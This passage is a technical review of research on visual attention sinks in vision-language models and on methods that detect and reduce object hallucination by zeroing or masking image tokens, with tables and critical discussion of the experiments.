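The score also does not use attention. Some tokens pass the threshold but receive little attention, and Kang and colleagues set these aside as unimportant. They therefore define sinks differently from Zhang and colleagues, who start from the attention a token receives.

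### Keys that point the same way as the text sink's key

An attention weight depends on the match between a query and a key. A massive activation can attract attention only through its effect on the token's key, so Zhang and colleagues examined the keys directly. They measured how closely each visual token's key points in the same direction as the text sink's key:

$$\tilde c_j = \frac{(k_j - \bar k)\cdot(k_t - \bar k)}{\lVert k_j - \bar k\rVert \,\lVert k_t - \bar k\rVert}$$

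Here *k<sub>j</sub>* is the key of visual token *j*, *k<sub>t</sub>* is the key of the text sink, and *k̄* is the average key of the visual tokens. Subtracting the average removes what the visual keys have in common. The result is 1 if the two keys point the same way and 0 if their directions are unrelated.

They compared this measure with five others in the seven models that have strong sinks. The table gives each measure's AUC, the percent chance that it ranks a randomly chosen sink above a randomly chosen other visual token, so random ranking would score 50.

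| Measure | Average AUC | AUC in the worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the text sink's key | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| The same, without subtracting the average key | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Long internal vector | 80.1 | 25.0 |
| Attention score varies little between question words | 78.4 | 65.0 |
| Short key | 77.4 | 49.0 |
| Short value vector | 72.0 | 8.0 |

The comparison uses the length of a token's internal vector as a proxy for massive activations. Kang and colleagues' score uses particular entries of the vector instead, so the comparison does not show how well that score would have done. Vector length reliably finds the sinks in Pixtral and the models built on Qwen3, but fails in Gemma-4, where the sinks' vectors are at most about twice as long as the median. Zhang and colleagues infer that a massive activation is only one of the ways a token can acquire a sink's key.

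When sinks are rare, an AUC of 99 can still mean that most of the top-ranked tokens are not sinks. A Gemma-4 image has about 1,080 visual tokens, so if 1 percent of them outrank a sink, about eleven tokens rank above it, and the smallest Gemma-4 model has fewer than three sinks per image. If we select as many top-ranked tokens as there are sinks, only 7 percent of the selected tokens are sinks in that model, compared with 95 percent or more in the three Qwen3-based models. Alignment therefore identifies individual sinks very well in the Qwen3-based models but only narrows the set of candidates in Gemma-4.

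To test whether the direction of the key causes the attention, Zhang and colleagues edited keys at one layer in four models, using 20 images. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the sink tokens received 68 percent of the visual attention. Their share fell to zero when the researchers removed the part of each key that lay along the text sink's direction, but only to 66 percent when they removed a random direction. The researchers also gave eight randomly chosen visual tokens the text sink's key. Those tokens then received 91 to 97 percent of the visual attention, depending on the model, whereas tokens given random keys of the same length received at most 9 percent.

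The second result follows almost directly from the attention formula. Apart from any adjustment for position, a token with the text sink's key gets the same score as the text sink, which is already the most attended token in the input. Removing the direction is the more informative test, because the sink could have received its attention because of some other part of its key.

Pixtral needed a different edit because its visual keys generally point away from the text sink's key, so a key with no component in that direction still stands out from the others. Setting the visual sink's component to zero only halved its share of attention, from 49 to 25 percent. Setting the component to zero in random ordinary tokens turned them into sinks, which together received 56 percent of the visual attention. Setting the visual sink's component to the median of the visual keys instead removed all attention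 to it.

### Sinks from the encoder and sinks from the language model

Sinks also exist in vision encoders without a language model attached. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2024) reported that a few patches in these encoders, mostly in uninformative background, develop unusually long vectors that contain information about the whole image. A common interpretation is that the encoder stores general information in patches that carry little information of their own. The paper added extra tokens, called registers, which take over this role, so fewer patches develop unusually long vectors.

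Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, traced such patches into the language model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, most visual tokens leave the encoder with a vector length below 60, but three to five per image have a length above 100. Across 300 image-question pairs, these tokens received about seven times as much attention from the language model as the others.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Sinks Help or Hurt*, call these V-sinks because they arise in the vision encoder. They use "L-sinks" for tokens that look ordinary when they leave the encoder and become sinks inside the language model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a token counts as a V-sink if entry 650 of its encoder vector is at least 60, and as an L-sink if entry 2533 of its vector inside the language model is at least 20. Kang and colleagues also use a threshold of 20, but they first divide the value by the root mean square.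 Across 300 photographs, images averaged 2.6 V-sinks and, from layer 2 on, about seven L-sinks per layer. The other 567 or so tokens were ordinary.

The two kinds form in different ways. A V-sink develops its large value at entry 650 in the encoder. The projector then mixes the entries, so no single entry dominates the long vector that enters the language model.

An L-sink gets its massive activation from the feed-forward networks in the language model's early layers, which process each position separately. The large value persists through the later layers because each layer adds to a token's state instead of replacing it. Text sinks form in the same way, with their large values in the same entries.

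Luo and colleagues describe V-sinks slightly differently. Near the end of LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model, they found raised values at entries 982, 2494 and 3263, none of which is a sink dimension for text. This is compatible with Choi and colleagues' account, which looked at V-sinks as they entered the language model. The values are also much smaller than those for L-sinks, since Luo and colleagues use a threshold of 4 for V-sinks and 20 for L-sinks.

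These marks seem to come from training the language model on images. Luo and colleagues followed a related model through training and found that no entry stood out while they were training only the projector. In the next stage, which also trained the language model, one entry reached values between 34 and 44. The encoder stayed the same throughout.

The division is less clean in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which has a different encoder and language model. The tokens that later become L-sinks already have somewhat longer vectors when they leave the encoder. By layer 4, both V-sinks and L-sinks have massive activations at the language model's sink dimension, so a score based on that dimension would probably pick up both kinds.

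In LLaVA-1.5-7B, by contrast, the score from Kang and colleagues should mostly find L-sinks, because V-sinks have their raised values elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues do not sort their sinks by origin, but most of them also seem to come from the language model, since the sinks appear late in Qwen3-VL and the two InternVL models differ despite having the same encoder. The main removal tests therefore mostly test L-sinks.

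### Removing the sinks

Kang and colleagues used attention knockout to stop the text tokens from attending to the visual sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B. This had little effect on the model's performance, whereas blocking the same number of random visual tokens caused a significant drop.

The result for random tokens is a little surprising because neighbouring patches usually carry similar information, and the control hides only about one visual token in 80 if there are about as many sinks as the seven L-sinks that Choi and colleagues count. Kang and colleagues also support their conclusion with a second measurement that doesn't depend on how hiding random tokens affects answers. They calculated the length of each token's weighted value vector, a measure Kobayashi and colleagues had used on BERT, and found that the sinks contributed much less than other visual tokens.

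Zhang and colleagues removed the sinks' pull more gently. At every layer, their edit selects visual tokens whose alignment with the text sink's key exceeds 0.5 and changes only one component of each selected key:

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \big(k_j \cdot \hat u - m\big)\,\hat u$$

Here *û* is the vector of length 1 in the direction of the text sink's key, and *m* is the median of *k* · *û* over all the visual tokens. Suppose that keys have two entries, *û* is (1, 0), *m* is 0.5 and a sink's key is (6, 1). The edit changes the key to (0.5, 1), so its dot product with a query of (2, 1) falls from 13 to 2. The token keeps its value vector and the rest of its key, so it can still attract attention for other reasons. If more than 2 percent of a layer's visual tokens qualify, the edit does not change that layer.

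The table shows the results on the 191 questions of V\*. The last two columns come from the unedited models, at the layer where the sinks are strongest. Contribution is the length of the sinks' summed output divided by the length of the total attention output.

| Model | Accuracy before → after | Same answer | Sinks' share of visual attention | Sinks' contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73% → 73% | 99% | 70% | 11% |
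| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73% → 73% | 98% | 75% | 13% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 71% → 68% | 94% | 29% | 3% |
| Pixtral-12B | 50% → 50% | 97% | 77% | 16% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 68% → 65% | 85% | 62% | 120% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 44% → 44% | 96% | 65% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 39% → 36% | 78% | 80% | 107% |

In the first four models, accuracy changed by at most three points, or about six questions. Nearly all the individual answers stayed the same, so few gains and losses cancelled out. The probabilities for the first word of the answer also barely changed. Zhang and colleagues then kept the edit on while InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral reasoned through 60 questions for up to 192 tokens, and the small differences did not grow.

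The contribution column shows why the sinks matter so little in these four models. Much like token A in the invented example, they have a large weight and almost no content. Their value vectors are less than a tenth as long as the median visual token's. These vectors also point roughly the same way as the text sink's, so the little they add resembles what the text sink already supplies. Subtracting the sinks' contribution hardly changed the direction of the attention output.

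In each model with strong sinks, the heads that attend most to the sinks attend least to the target object. Heads that gave most of their visual attention to the sinks gave the target about a tenth of the share it would get under uniform attention, while heads that gave the sinks less than half gave the target 10 to 30 times that share. The sinks seem to collect attention mainly in heads that are not locating the object, so they don't obviously take attention away from the evidence the model needs.

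After the edit, the text sink's share of all the attention from the question rose by 10 to 21 percentage points, and attention to the target stayed about the same. Zhang and colleagues describe the visual sinks' attention as "borrowed" from the text sink. Softmax partly explains the increase, because attention freed from one token goes to the others in proportion to their existing weights. If a head gives 70 percent of its attention to the text sink, 15 percent to visual sinks and 15 percent to everything else, removing the visual sinks would leave the text sink with 82 percent and everything else with 18 percent. The matching keys and value vectors are better evidence than this increase that the two kinds of sink are related.

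The edit changes the attention map much more than the answers. In the same four models, the most-attended visual token was never on the target before the edit. Afterwards it was on the target in 16 to 72 percent of images, because the sinks no longer outranked it. This matters for methods that use the map to choose which part of an image to enlarge or which tokens to drop.

The edit can harm small models. Qwen3-VL-2B has weak sinks, yet its V\* accuracy fell from 68 to 61 percent, and it lost 13 to 14 points on HR-Bench, another test of detail in large images. Zhang and colleagues traced the damage to layer 2, where the edit selected ordinary tokens and turned them into a new sink with nearly 1,000 times the uniform share of attention. Restricting the edit to the upper three quarters of the layers brought V\* accuracy back to 65 percent, close to the 66 percent the unedited model scored in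 a second run. The loss was therefore a side effect of the edit, not evidence that the model needed its sinks.

### Why Gemma-4 is different

The visual sinks in the three Gemma-4 models have a similar alignment to the text sink, but they supply most of the attention output in their layers. Their contribution can exceed 100 percent because other tokens partly cancel it. In Gemma-4-E2B, after the sinks' contribution was subtracted, the remaining output pointed in a direction almost unrelated to that of the original output.

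The cause is the sliding window that most of Gemma-4's layers use. An image at the highest setting takes up about 1,080 tokens, so in those layers the tokens of a question placed after it cannot attend to the text before the image, including the text sink.

Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by shrinking each image to 261 tokens, so that the whole prompt fitted inside the window. The image's share of the question's attention fell from between 51 and 60 percent to between 14 and 19 percent, while the text before the image received 37 to 49 percent. Attention to the strongest visual token fell by a factor of three to five. Shrinking the images also removed detail, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the window, but the size of the shift makes the explanation plausible.

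They interpret Gemma-4's visual sinks as stand-ins for the missing text sink. This fits the results only loosely, because once the model could attend to the text sink, the sink received little of the attention, and most of the attention spread over the rest of the text before the image. It may be more accurate to say that the visual sinks receive attention that would otherwise go to text.

It is also unclear how much Gemma-4's answers depend on its sinks. The key edit changed more answers than it did in the first four models, but it did not remove the sinks. In Gemma-4-12B, the strongest visual token's average share of attention fell only from 15 to 13 percent, so the changed answers could come from the edit's effects on other tokens. On the 4K version of HR-Bench, the same edit hardly changed the probabilities for the first word in any of the three models, and Zhang and colleagues have not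 found out why.

The sinks could contribute a lot to the output without supplying visual information. If a sink added nearly the same vector for every photograph, the later layers could depend on it without getting any information about the scene from it. One could test this by replacing Gemma-4's sinks with those from a different image and checking whether the answer changes.

### What information the sinks carry

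Several experiments show that sinks contain information about the scene. The standard method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of an image from a model's internal vectors. If the probe does well on new images, the vectors contain information about that property in an easily readable form.

Luo and colleagues trained probes on the output of two vision encoders, CLIP and SigLIP, using 4,000 COCO images for training and 1,000 for testing. For each image, they averaged the V-sinks into one vector and compared it with the average of five random other tokens. The table shows how often the probes were right:

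| Property | Guessing | CLIP: other tokens | CLIP: V-sinks | SigLIP: other tokens | SigLIP: V-sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of object | 10% | 51% | 87% | 65% | 85% |
| Brightness of the scene | 25% | 36% | 65% | 52% | 72% |
| Number of objects | 25% | 45% | 56% | 50% | 60% |
| Quadrant that contains the object | 25% | 30% | 31% | 28% | 35% |

V-sinks are clearly better for identifying the type of object and the brightness of the scene, but they carry very little information about where the object is. For CLIP, the one- or two-point advantage on location could easily be chance with 1,000 test images.

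Luo and colleagues also checked which words the V-sinks correspond to. They passed visual tokens through LLaVA-1.5-7B while blocking the exchange of information between them, then decoded the results into words. For 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people, the V-sinks often decoded to words for the main subject, while other tokens did so far less often. The inert tokens of Chen and colleagues, by contrast, decode to the same unrelated string in most layers.

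Choi and colleagues extended the probing to L-sinks and to every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model. They used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple solid shapes, and trained probes to predict how many objects a scene contains, how large the largest one is, and which colours and shapes are present. On all four tasks, the probes did better with V-sinks or L-sinks than with a sample of five ordinary tokens, and the gap was largest for counting. For colour and shape, the ordinary tokens gradually caught up in later layers. The information in the sinks stayed as easy to read, or became easier, from layer to layer.

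So L-sinks contain information about the scene, even though they form in the same way as text sinks. But five random tokens are a weak comparison, because much of a CLEVR image is plain background and five patches out of 576 can easily miss most of the objects. The probes show that a sink summarises the scene better than a few random patches do, but not that it contains anything missing from the other 560 or so tokens taken together. The comparison with all the other tokens matters more for predicting the effect of removing the sinks.

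### Whether the model uses this information

Luo and colleagues tested more directly whether the model uses its V-sinks by running it with only those tokens as visual input, or with every visual token except them. They collected 600 image-question pairs from five benchmarks and had GPT-4o rate how complex each image was and how much each question concerned the image as a whole. With V-sinks alone, the model performed well on the group with simple images, which they call global tasks. Leaving out the V-sinks improved performance on questions about details in complex images.

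A handful of tokens can be enough for some questions, but the benchmarks include ScienceQA and MathVista, where the text of a question sometimes reveals a lot about the answer. Neither set-up shows how many of the global questions the model could answer without an image. The improvement on detailed questions does not have this problem, and it suggests that V-sinks can interfere when a question needs local evidence.

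Choi and colleagues varied the sinks' influence in smaller steps. They changed one layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B at a time, multiplying the keys of the V-sinks by a number *s* between 0 and 1, and the keys of all other visual tokens by 1 − *s*. They tried eleven values of *s* in each of the 32 layers and measured accuracy on ten kinds of task from two benchmarks, MMStar and CV-Bench.

The best setting depended on the task and the layer. On MMStar's fine-grained perception questions, it raised accuracy by up to 6.5 points. On logical reasoning, it raised accuracy by 7.1 points at layer 4 but made no improvement at most later layers. Every setting lowered accuracy on coarse perception, which covers the general content of an image. For reasoning tasks, the best setting favoured the V-sinks in 26 of the 32 layers, while fine-grained perception usually benefited from weakening them.

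Choi and colleagues chose the best of eleven settings using the same questions they report results on, so some of the gain is luck. Baseline accuracy on several MMStar tasks was also close to chance. The largest gain, 12 points on science and technology questions, started from 17.2 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. An edit could raise that score just by making the model choose more evenly among the options. The CV-Bench results are more convincing, because the baselines were between 48 and 67 percent and the best settings still gained 4 to 6 points.

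The meaning of the scaling is not straightforward either. Multiplying a key by *s* multiplies its attention score by *s*:

$$\frac{q \cdot (s\,k)}{\sqrt{d_k}} = s \cdot \frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

A smaller *s* reduces the token's attention if the score is positive, but increases it if the score is negative, because it moves the score up towards zero. Setting *s* to zero does not remove the token, because a score of zero still produces a positive weight. When Zhang and colleagues set one component of ordinary keys to zero in Pixtral, those tokens similarly became sinks. A preferred setting of 0.2 for the V-sinks therefore does not prove that the model does better when it attends to them less.

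The two multipliers also always sum to 1, so none of the eleven settings reproduces the unmodified model, in which both would equal 1. At *s* = 0.5, every visual key is half its normal length. This could explain why every setting harmed coarse perception. The harm may come from disturbing attention to the image as a whole and have little to do with the balance between V-sinks and other tokens.

Choi and colleagues repeated the scaling at seven layers of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which has a baseline of 61.9 percent on MMStar, compared with 33.3 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The best settings again varied by task and layer, and six to eight of the ten tasks improved at each layer tested. But the largest gains were only about 3 points, even with the same advantage from picking the best of eleven settings. V-sinks may have less effect in stronger models, or the large gains in LLaVA-1.5 may partly reflect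 its weak baseline.

### Do the two sides conflict?

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing results on different tokens. The removal tests by Kang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues mainly concern sinks that arise in the language model (L-sinks), while the evidence that sinks affect accuracy comes from V-sinks. When Choi and colleagues gave L-sinks a separate multiplier from ordinary tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the best setting improved accuracy by only another 0.2 points on average. This is consistent with the finding that removing L-sinks makes little difference.

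L-sinks still do well in the probes, so they contain a lot of information but have little influence. One possible explanation is that other tokens carry the same information, so the model loses nothing when the L-sinks are removed. Another is that the information stays in the token. A probe reads a token's whole internal vector, but an attention head passes on only the token's value vector, and those value vectors were very short in the four models where Zhang and colleagues stopped the sinks from attracting attention. Nobody has yet run both the probes and the value measurements on the same sinks, so the second explanation combines results from different models.

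V\* and HR-Bench ask about small details, and Luo and colleagues would expect sinks to be useless or even harmful on such questions. Zhang and colleagues' removal results are strong evidence for those questions but weaker evidence for questions about a scene's general character. A fairly simple experiment would be to mask V-sinks, L-sinks and equal numbers of ordinary tokens in one model, on both kinds of question. Existing studies cover parts of this comparison, but they use different models and definitions of a sink.

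V-sinks may contribute to hallucination by adding to the contextual prior. A token that encodes the scene as a kitchen, but holds little information about where anything is, might make the model more likely to mention a microwave when the image has none. The probe results are consistent with this but do not test it, because the probes cover objects and properties that are in the image. A direct test would remove only the V-sinks and count the invented objects in the captions. L-sinks are a less likely cause in the models where stopping them from attracting attention leaves the answers almost unchanged, although that evidence comes from multiple-choice questions rather than long descriptions, where most invented objects appear.

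## Removing the tokens that a hallucinated word attends to

Che and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe a photograph of a fruit stand in detail. The stand had bananas, kiwis and papayas, but the model described bananas, apples and oranges. To trace the mistake to parts of the image, the researchers found the visual tokens that received the most attention as the model wrote "apple" and "orange". They took the top five for each word or word fragment, 14 tokens in all, and set them to zero. The new description had no apples or oranges, and it mentioned the kiwis.

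Zeroing only three of the 14 tokens had the same effect. All three were in the lower part of the papayas, and the logit lens decoded them to "apple" and "orange". Visual tokens can't attend to later text, so the model must have misidentified this part of the image before it generated any words. Che and colleagues call such tokens hallucinatory image tokens, because removing them makes a particular hallucinated object disappear. They differ from visual attention sinks, whose removal usually makes little difference.

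### Where hallucinated words attend

This approach needs a layer where attention falls on the object the model is naming. For each layer, Che and colleagues measured how much of an object word's visual attention fell inside the object's annotated box. Across 500 COCO images, the share was above 55 percent in layers 10 to 25 of LLaVA-1.5 and highest in layer 15. Large objects inflate this figure, since a box that covers half the image would get half of the attention even if attention were spread evenly, but the comparison between layers is still useful. In most layers, attention gathered on a few sink-like tokens, a pattern that was much weaker in layer 15.

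A hallucinated word has no matching object in the image to attend to. In the examples from layer 15, its attention was sometimes scattered and sometimes concentrated on one region, which often resembled the missing object. The attention went to a microwave for a hallucinated television and to a black notebook for a hallucinated laptop. Che and colleagues attribute these mistakes to visual bias. But for a hallucinated baseball glove, all the attention went to a baseball. A baseball doesn't look much like a glove but often appears with one, so this example fits the contextual prior at least as well as it fits visual bias.

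### The test on 200 images

To see how general the effect is, Che and colleagues built Hall-COCO, a set of 200 COCO images that reliably make LLaVA-1.5 hallucinate. They used GPT-4o to find likely hallucinations in the model's descriptions, and human annotators then identified the specific objects. The set has 284 hallucinated objects and 333 real ones.

Zeroing the top five tokens for each hallucinated word removed 74 percent of the hallucinated objects. Every description contained at least one hallucinated object before the change, and 32 percent did afterwards. Most of the zeroed tokens were only candidates, though, because the researchers zeroed all five without checking which ones mattered, unlike in the fruit-stand image, where they searched for the smallest sufficient set.

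They also zeroed the tokens that each real object's word attended to most. With eight tokens zeroed per word, about 80 percent of the hallucinated objects disappeared, but only about 10 percent of the real ones. The real objects that disappeared were mostly small or at the edge of the picture. One was a baseball on the ground, so small that the zeroed tokens covered all of it. A microwave that was partly outside the frame also disappeared. "Microwave" consists of three word fragments, each with its own top five tokens, so the method zeroed more tokens for it than for a shorter word.

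### EAZY step by step

In real use, nobody has marked the hallucinated objects in advance. EAZY, the method that Che and colleagues built on this finding, uses the difference between real and hallucinated objects to detect them:

1. The model describes the image as usual.
2. A standard language-processing tool picks out the object words in the description.
3. For each object word, EAZY finds the *K* visual tokens that receive the most attention in a chosen layer. It uses five tokens from layer 15 for LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, and three tokens from layer 18 for Shikra.
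4. It zeroes all of these tokens at once, and the model writes a second description. EAZY treats any object that is missing from it as hallucinated.
5. It restores the tokens of the objects that survived, leaves the others at zero, and has the model write the final description.

The set of tokens that stay at zero is

$$Z = \bigcup_{i \in H} \operatorname{top}_K \{a_{ij}\}$$

where *H* is the set of object words that disappeared in step 4, and *a<sub>ij</sub>* is the attention weight from word *i* to visual token *j*. In the fruit-stand image, EAZY starts with the tokens for bananas, apples and oranges. The bananas survive the second description, so their tokens come back for the third.

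On Hall-COCO, this procedure correctly classified 78.8 percent of the objects LLaVA-1.5 mentioned as real or hallucinated. The best rival method, which uses the highest probability that the logit lens gives to an object's name, was right for 62.6 percent. Labeling every object real would have been right for 54 percent. EAZY was less accurate on LLaVA-NeXT (71.9 percent) and Shikra (69.0 percent).

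Detection looks easier on Hall-COCO than it would be in ordinary use, because nearly half of the dataset's objects are hallucinated. Going by the published precision and recall, EAZY flagged about 73 percent of the hallucinated objects and 17 percent of the real ones. In ordinary COCO descriptions, about 14 percent of the objects that LLaVA-1.5 mentions are hallucinated. At the same rates, EAZY would flag about 105 hallucinated objects and 142 real ones for every 1,000 objects mentioned, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. The 17 percent of real objects flagged is also higher than the 10 percent that disappeared in the earlier test, even though that test zeroed more tokens per word. This may be because detection zeroes the tokens of all the objects together.

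The table shows the results on ordinary images. It gives changes relative to greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token.

| Model | Tokens zeroed (average) | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 9 of 576 | 49.6 → 38.8 | 14.4 → 11.4 | 82.20 → 85.78 |
| Shikra-7B | 5 of 256 | 55.8 → 26.6 | 15.4 → 8.9 | 81.05 → 82.38 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 41 of 2,880 | 32.8 → 26.8 | 9.1 → 8.3 | 82.24 → 85.40 |

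On CHAIR-S, EAZY beat all six methods that Che and colleagues compared it with. But for LLaVA-1.5, both CHAIR scores fell by only about a fifth, whereas 74 percent of hallucinated objects disappeared on Hall-COCO. Some of the gap must come from detection, because on CHAIR, EAZY has to detect the hallucinated objects itself. CHAIR also counts any new hallucinations in the final description. The researchers also chose *K* by its CHAIR score, which probably inflates the results slightly.

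The POPE gains are harder to attribute to zeroing the tokens. Beam search alone, which keeps several candidate answers open without changing the image, raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 from 82.20 with greedy decoding to 84.60. The greedy baseline also looks low. It is an average over all three POPE settings, yet Liu and colleagues reported 84.2 for the same model in the adversarial setting, which is usually the hardest.

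Zeroing so few tokens does little harm to general performance. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens*, the conference version of the same work by Che, Liu and colleagues, reports that LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 1510.7 to 1496.2 on MME and from 64.3 to 64.1 on MMBench, two broad benchmarks. Neither version gives the length of the descriptions or the share of real objects they mention, so it's unclear how much of the CHAIR improvement comes from shorter or less complete descriptions.

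### Equal attention, different content

A common explanation for hallucination is that the model attends too little to the image. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang and colleagues tested this by having LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images and recording how much each generated word attended to the image as a whole.

Words that don't name objects attended very little to the image after the first two layers. Object words attended to both image and text in layers 1 and 2, mostly to text in layers 3 to 19, mostly to the image in layers 20 to 27, and back to text in the last five layers. In layers 20 to 27, words for hallucinated objects attended to the image about as much as words for real objects did.

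The researchers then applied the logit lens to the visual tokens that received the most attention in those layers. When the model correctly mentioned a suitcase, these tokens decoded to fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it hallucinated a cell phone, it attended to a blurry patch of ground whose tokens didn't decode to anything like a phone.

Finally, Wang and colleagues painted over the most-attended patches in the image itself and had the model describe it again. Some hallucinations disappeared. The patches behind these were often blurry or ambiguous, such as a round, ceramic-looking area that the model had called a bowl. The researchers call these errors visual uncertainty hallucinations. Other hallucinations remained, and the attention moved to a different part of the image. The new patches decoded to objects that were there, but the model still wrote the wrong word. The researchers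 attribute these errors to the contextual prior, as when a model mentions a microwave in a kitchen that has none. The first type was about twice as common as the second.

This ratio is useful, but it measures only how often masking removes a hallucination. Wang and colleagues infer the cause of each hallucination from that result. A hallucination could remain for other reasons. If several patches look like a bowl and the mask covers only some of them, the word "bowl" will remain even though the mistake is visual. Some of the most-attended tokens might also be attention sinks, and masking those would probably not remove the hallucination. Both possibilities would make the contextual prior look more common than it is. It could also look less common than it is, because masking a baseball could remove a hallucinated glove that the model mentioned only because the two go together.

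### Two remedies

Wang and colleagues first need to find the hallucinated words. Their detector, the Logit-Lens Consistency Check, treats a word as naming an object if the word gives the image an average of more than 15 percent of its attention in layers 20 to 27. It then decodes the three visual tokens that the word attends to most. If none decodes to a word close enough in meaning to the original, as "vehicle" is to "car", the check labels the object hallucinated. On 500 COCO images, the check had a precision of 0.79, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.79, compared with an F1 of 0.68 for the best of three earlier detectors.

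The first remedy is High-Attention Regions Masking, or HARM. It paints the most-attended patches black or in the image's average colour and has the model write a new description. If the new description omits the hallucinated word, no further step is needed.

If the word is still there, the second remedy, Visual Evidence Enhanced Decoding (VEED), changes how the model chooses it. VEED mixes two sets of vocabulary scores:

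$$p_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big((1-\alpha)\, W_U h_{\max} + \alpha\, z_t^{\text{mask}}\big)$$

Here *z<sub>t</sub>*<sup>mask</sup> contains the model's normal scores for the next word, given the masked image. *W<sub>U</sub>h*<sub>max</sub> contains the logit lens scores for the visual token that currently receives the most attention, and *α* sets the balance between the two. Suppose the model is about to write "microwave" while attending to an oven. With invented scores and *α* = 0.7, the calculation could be:

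| Word | Model's score | Logit lens score | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| microwave | 5 | 1 | 3.8 |
| oven | 4 | 6 | 4.6 |

The model alone scores "microwave" above "oven", but the mixed scores reverse that order. VEED can help only if the attended patch decodes to something sensible, so it may work less well in models such as Qwen2-VL-2B, where few visual tokens decoded to the correct object.

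Together, the detector and the two remedies reduced hallucination in all four models on CHAIR:

| Model | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.8 → 26.8 | 20.4 → 10.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 47.8 → 31.3 | 19.8 → 12.4 |
| Shikra-7B | 58.4 → 31.4 | 22.2 → 12.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.4 → 24.0 | 12.7 → 8.3 |

On AMBER, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with a hallucination fell from 32.0 to 14.7 percent, while the share of annotated objects that it mentioned barely changed, from 51.0 to 51.2 percent. Unlike the evidence for EAZY, these results show that the model was not just avoiding mistakes by naming fewer objects.

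One comparison method, PAI, provides some evidence against the argument that lack of attention isn't the problem. PAI increases attention to the visual tokens, and it reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-S to 29.8, nearly as low as the 26.8 that Wang and colleagues achieved. If hallucinated objects already get enough attention, it is not obvious why adding more should help so much. But PAI also contrasts the model's scores with those it would give without the image, which could account for some of the improvement.

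### Comparing the two studies

Che and colleagues take their tokens from layer 15, while Wang and colleagues use layers 20 to 27 and describe layer 15 as one where attention goes mostly to text. These findings are compatible because Che and colleagues look for the layer where visual attention is best aimed at the object, regardless of how much there is, while Wang and colleagues look for the layers with the most visual attention.

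The exact choice of layer may not matter much. EAZY's CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5 was 38.8 with tokens from layer 15, 39.8 with layer 10 and 41.7 with layer 25. The two studies also found fairly similar success rates for removal. A ratio of two to one means that masking removed about 67 percent of hallucinations, compared with 74 percent on Hall-COCO.

They disagree more clearly about what the tokens contain. In the fruit-stand image, the three important tokens decoded to "apple" and "orange", neither of which was in the image. If the tokens decoded the same way in layers 20 to 27, the Logit-Lens Consistency Check would have accepted both words as real. There may be two kinds of visual mistake, one where the model confidently misidentifies a patch and one where the patch contains nothing clear. The check should catch only the second kind. Che and colleagues note that the logit lens doesn't identify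 all hallucinatory image tokens, so the fruit stand may be an unusually clear example.

The final scores are hard to compare because the two papers' CHAIR-I baselines for LLaVA-1.5-7B differ by six points. With beam search, the baselines are 12.9 and 20.1. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a third figure of 16.2. Within each paper, EAZY reduced CHAIR-I by 21 percent and the combination of HARM and VEED reduced it by 51 percent. HARM and VEED together are probably more effective than EAZY, but nobody has run both methods on the same images with the same scoring.

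### Do these tokens cause the hallucination?

Both studies change the image tokens and find that the hallucination disappears. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with attention.

However, neither EAZY's main experiments nor its appendices include a control that zeroes the same number of other tokens. Its comparison of replacement methods includes a "random" condition, but this puts a randomly chosen token's vector in the same most-attended positions, so it doesn't test whether replacing tokens in other positions would have worked as well. Wang and colleagues don't mask other regions in their main experiments either.

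The control matters because a hallucinated word may be easy to remove. Fazli and colleagues found that hallucinated words have lower probabilities than true ones, so a small change anywhere in the image might be enough to replace them with other words. Each word also depends on the text before it, so one early difference can change everything after it. In one of EAZY's examples, zeroing a single token removed a hallucinated baseball glove and cell phone and corrected the number of cats and cups. One patch is unlikely to have been the visual source of all four mistakes. More likely, the change led to a different description that happened to avoid them.

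The test on real objects is a partial control. If zeroing a few tokens scrambled the description, more than 10 percent of real objects should have disappeared. But a real sofa covers perhaps 100 tokens, so zeroing eight leaves most of them intact, while a hallucinated object may depend on three or four ambiguous patches. The difference in how often real and hallucinated objects disappeared could therefore reflect the amount of visual evidence for each word. Small real objects also disappeared, which supports this explanation. A fairer comparison would match hallucinated objects with real ones of similar probability and size.

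It would also help to keep the description the same up to the hallucinated word and measure only how that word's probability changes. One could zero the word's most-attended tokens in one run and an equal number of other tokens in another. A fall in probability could not then be due to differences in the earlier text.

Zeros are an unusual input, but that is probably a smaller problem, because most of the hallucinated objects also disappeared when Che and colleagues replaced the tokens with ordinary visual vectors.

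Zhao and colleagues also tested several ways of removing visual information. Their method, SAFE, compares the model's predictions with and without that information and penalises words that depend little on the image. On an open-ended hallucination benchmark where higher is better, SAFE scored 3.55 when zeros replaced the visual tokens and 3.48 with a vector trained to represent "no visual input". Shuffling the tokens gave 3.22 and random noise 3.15. Zeros thus performed about as well as the trained vector. However, this experiment replaced the whole image, and a few zeros among hundreds of normal tokens could have a different effect.

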